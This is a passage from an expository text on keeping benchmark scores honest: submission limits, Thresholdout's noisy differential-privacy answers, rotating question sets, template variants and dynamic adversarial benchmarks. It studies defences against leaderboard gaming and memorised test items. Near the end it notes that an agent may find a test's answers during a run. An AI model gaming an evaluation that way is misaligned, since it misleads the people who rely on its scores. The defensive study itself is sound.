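A stricter version of secrecy is a final hidden set that the organiser uses only once, as Kaggle does to rank entries when a competition closes. Competitors get no feedback from it, so the simple error bound holds for all the finalists together. For 200 finalists and 4,000 items, the bound is 3.4 points. The drawback is that these items cannot help anyone improve a model. The method suits contests with a closing date, which research benchmarks seldom have. Once the organiser publishes the final scores, the next developer can learn from them. Dwork, Feldman and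 colleagues (2015) observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that people rarely use such a set only once.

Limiting submissions is cheaper, but it only slows the leak of information about the test answers. On 4,000 yes/no items, cutting the boosting attack from 500 submissions to 20 reduces its gain from about 8 points to 1.6. For 20 adaptive submissions, the general guarantee is still only that scores are within about 15 points of true accuracy. The limit also has to cover everyone who shares information. Two hundred teams with 20 submissions each can make 4,000 in total, and one person can evade a per-account limit by opening several accounts. Limiting submissions gives honest developers less feedback too.

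### Noisy answers and a budget

Dwork and colleagues designed a method, Thresholdout, that lets people use a hidden set many times by telling them very little about it. The developer has a training set, and the organiser has both that set and a hidden one, called the holdout. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each model submitted, the method does the following:

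1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Measure the model's score on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two scores differ by less than T, with some random noise added to the threshold, report the training score.
4. Otherwise, report the holdout score plus random noise, lower the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

With a threshold of 4 points, a budget of 100 and no noise in the threshold, a model that scores 82 percent in training and 80 on the holdout gets the reply 82. The developer could have computed that number without the holdout, and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. A model that scores 95 in training and 81 on the holdout might get the reply 81.4, and the budget falls to 99. The developer therefore learns more than rough agreement only when a model has overfitted the training set.

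They tested this on random data with 10,000 attributes and unrelated yes/no labels. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label looked similar on the training set and the holdout, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout of 10,000 items was above 63 percent, but its true accuracy was 50 percent. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most the threshold of 4 points. In a second test, 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

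The noise makes the replies differentially private, a term from the study of confidential data. Replies are differentially private if changing any one item in the data hardly alters the chance of any reply. Formally, for two test sets that differ in one item and any group R of possible replies,

Pr(reply in R, first set) ≤ e^ε · Pr(reply in R, second set) + δ,

where ε and δ are small. A developer who sees only such replies can't fit a model closely to particular items, because the replies would have been much the same without any one of them. Hardt uses a theorem that makes this precise. If a model results from a differentially private process on enough random items, its measured and true scores differ by more than 18ε with probability below δ/ε.

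Privacy also explains how many scores a test set can support. Changing one of n items moves a score by at most 1/n, so noise of about 1/(ε₀n) makes one reply private with parameter ε₀. Over k replies the parameter grows to about ε₀√k, ignoring logarithms, even if every model depends on the replies before it. To keep the error near τ, the organiser needs ε₀ of about τ/√k, which makes the noise about √k/(τn). That noise must also stay below τ, so n must be at least about √k/τ². The number of usable scores therefore grows with the square of the number of items, the rate Google Research gives for the reusable holdout.

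Thresholdout does better than this because only models that exceed the threshold use up privacy. The total number of submissions can be exponential in n, as long as B grows more slowly than n².

However, for 500 submissions, an error of 5 points and 95 percent confidence, the published theorem requires about 6.5 million holdout items per unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Another difficulty is that large networks often score almost 100 percent on their training data, so nearly every submission would exceed the threshold and use up budget. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace the training score. An organiser could use a public validation set, which would work until developers overfitted that too.

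For leaderboards, Google Research recommends the Ladder, because reporting only the best score allows better accuracy. Hardt later added privacy noise to it to make the Shaky Ladder. The bound on its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many items instead of eight, again ignoring logarithms. The Shaky Ladder also withstood an attack that badly biased the original Ladder.

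### Protecting a program's random choices

The same mathematics can protect the random choices inside a program. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that process data one item at a time without storing it all, such as one that estimates how many different visitors a website has had. These programs make random choices, and their usual guarantees assume a fixed adversary. An adaptive adversary who sees the running estimates can learn about those choices and pick later items that make the estimate wrong. This can happen unintentionally whenever one part of a system reacts to another part's estimates.

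One safe method is to run many copies of the program with independent random choices and stop relying on a copy once it has revealed a new estimate. This is like using a fresh test set for every score. The number of copies depends on λ, the maximum number of times the estimate can change noticeably. A visitor count that rises to a million in steps of 10 percent changes about 145 times, so the method needs about 145 copies.

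Hassidim and colleagues keep all their copies in use. The program repeats its old estimate until a noisy vote shows that about half of the copies disagree with it, then reports a differentially private median of their estimates. The vote uses the same technique as Thresholdout's noisy threshold. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) emphasises that the privacy protects the copies' random numbers, not the people in the data. The program hides these numbers just as Thresholdout hides the test items.

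The resources required grow in matching ways. In the table, k is the number of scores and m is the length of the data stream. The entries leave out constants and, in the last two rows, logarithms.

| Method | Test items needed | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything fixed in advance | log k | log m |
| Fresh randomness for each new answer | k | λ |
| Differential privacy | √k | √λ |

Quicksort cannot use this defence against McIlroy's live attack. It has to compare the pivot with one item after another, which reveals the pivot, and it needs exact answers to those comparisons.

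### Replacing items on a schedule

Unlike noisy scores, fresh items also deal with memorised answers. Old items can lose their value quickly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models (models before any fine-tuning) wrote out complete test questions and answers after seeing a few other examples from the same benchmark.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) tries to limit gaming by changing its questions. It has 1,000 questions, drawn partly from recent mathematics contests, news articles and research abstracts. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of them, so the whole set changes in roughly six months. The organisers withhold new questions for a month, so about a sixth of the set is private at any time.

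This limits memorising but does not prevent it. If a model with a true score of 60 percent had memorised every public question, it would score about 93 percent. Comparing that with its score on the private questions would reveal the memorising. But there are only about 167 private questions, which gives a sampling error of 3.8 points for such a model, so a gain of a few points from memorising would be hard to detect. Allouah and Duchi's attack on LiveBench used saved results from a fixed set of questions, so it did not test how much the updates help.

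The upkeep takes regular work. White and colleagues planned to run up to 50 models on 200 questions each month, which means collecting as many as 10,000 answers. Automation can make the questions cheap to write. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, uses AI agents to write new questions, and an update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. In a manual check, 96.06 percent of the answers were correct, which suggests about 230 wrong answers among its 5,900 questions. An error rate of 4 percent matters when the leading models are a point or two apart.

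Tasks for agents need more care, because each comes with a working environment and a grader. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tasks decay even if nobody memorises them. Better models find valid solutions that the grader rejects, and changes to the surrounding software break the assumptions behind a test. Its remedy combines user reports, agents' logs and automated checks with repairs that a person must approve.

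New questions also make scores from different dates harder to compare. Quicksort returns the same sorted values whichever pivots it draws, but a model's score depends on which questions it is asked. LiveBench's organisers prefer to retire the oldest and easiest tasks, so a model that hasn't changed may score lower after an update. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores within a release can be compared directly.

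Evaluators can link two releases by running some of the same models on both, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends. Suppose model A scores 70 percent on the old questions and 64 on the new, while model B scores 68 on the new. If the new questions are 6 points harder for both models, B would have scored about 74 on the old ones. But if A had memorised some of the old questions, part of its drop is not due to difficulty, and the estimate for B is too high.

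*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies a more elaborate form of this idea to 733 model versions. It uses models with results from several periods to put old and new benchmarks on one scale. The correlation between actual and fitted scores was 0.88 for the median benchmark and 0.70 for the worst. A single scale is useful for long-run trends, but it can hide real differences between tasks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) also fits one scale. Its basic method assumes that models rank in the same order on every benchmark, so it offers an optional correction.

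### Variants from templates

A program can easily produce new items by filling in a template. For example, "A baker fills x trays with y rolls each and sells z rolls. How many are left?" gives a million questions if each letter can take 100 values. *LPDS* (2026) explains that such variants differ in wording and numbers but share the same reasoning. Anyone who has learned to compute xy − z can answer them all.

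Templates resemble a weak random generator because little of their randomness affects how a problem is solved. Twenty bits go into choosing the baker's numbers, but none of them changes the method. Choosing among 100 templates adds fewer than seven bits.

The shortage of variety also limits what more questions can reveal. Suppose that there are t templates with m variants each, and that a model's results on two variants of the same template have correlation ρ. For estimating the average score, the tm questions are worth about

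tm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, made 20 variants from each of 100 templates for school mathematics, giving 2,000 questions in each of 15 languages. If ρ were 0.5, those 2,000 would be worth about 190 independent questions, and no number of variants could raise that above 200.

Variants expose models that have memorised exact questions. Enevoldsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the names and numbers lowered scores significantly. But variants can miss a model trained on other versions of the same problems, which *DVD* (2026) calls variant contamination. Enevoldsen and colleagues released their templates and code, which helps research but lets any developer generate practice questions.

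Writing templates also takes skilled work. The team used 24 translators, then had a strong model attempt 20 variants of each problem and checked the templates for those it failed. One question about dice turned out to have two defensible answers.

### Items written to defeat current models

For some benchmarks, people find questions that the best current model gets wrong, add them to the data, and repeat with the next model. This method is closer to McIlroy's attack than to a random pivot, because the data adapt to the system under test. It keeps the benchmark difficult, but the new items are not a random draw from the source, so a model's score on them doesn't estimate its true score.

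The hope is that training on such items will keep improving models. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that progress can stall after three rounds. In their model, each round works as follows:

1. Developers train a model on the current mixture of data, with an error of at most ε on that mixture.
2. People find all the cases in the full source that the model gets wrong.
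3. The organisers add those cases to the mixture.

If ε were zero, no two models would make the same mistake, because each would have learned every earlier failure. A majority vote of three models would then always be right. With a small positive ε, three rounds still reduce the vote's error to about ε² if the starting data resemble the full source. But Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, no matter how many more rounds follow or how the organisers weight the data.

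A later model can fail on cases that earlier models had learned to handle. If ε is 5 percent and every round's failures have equal weight, each part of the mixture makes up less than 5 percent of it once there are more than 20 parts. A model can then get one part entirely wrong and still meet its target.

Wrong labels make this worse. If more than a fraction ε of the items have random labels, the search for failures keeps finding those items, and they can become a substantial part of the mixture.

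The proof shows only that stalling is possible, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process, 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The error levelled off above zero in both, although they had chosen the data so that a perfect score was possible. They used small models and simulated annotators, so the result is weak evidence of where a real benchmark would stall. A more complex design that repeats the three-round process three times lowers the error to about ε³, but it needs nine rounds of data collection, each dependent on the last.

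### A counterpart to introsort

Like introsort's depth limit, Thresholdout's budget counts signs of trouble and stops the ordinary process when there are too many. Introsort can then finish sorting the same list with heapsort, but Thresholdout has to refuse further answers, and the n² limit probably rules out any practical method that could keep answering. The organiser's fallback is to collect a new test set.

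An organiser could combine the two by giving noisy scores until the budget runs out and then replacing every item. This would provably limit errors from repeated scoring, but with the published constants it would need far more items than most benchmarks have. A single fresh set for models that are already final needs far fewer items and gives a stronger guarantee for the few scores it covers.

Introsort's bound holds for every input, but even a fresh test set protects only against errors that come from the choice of items. It cannot correct a faulty grader, and an agent may still find the answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues argue that benchmark authors cannot rule this out in advance, because it depends on what a particular model could reach in a particular run, so evaluators have to check each run. In their audit of 41 documents, including evaluation papers and material from AI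 developers, none addressed all five types of contamination. The people who coded the documents often disagreed about which types applied, so that finding is only a rough guide to current practice.
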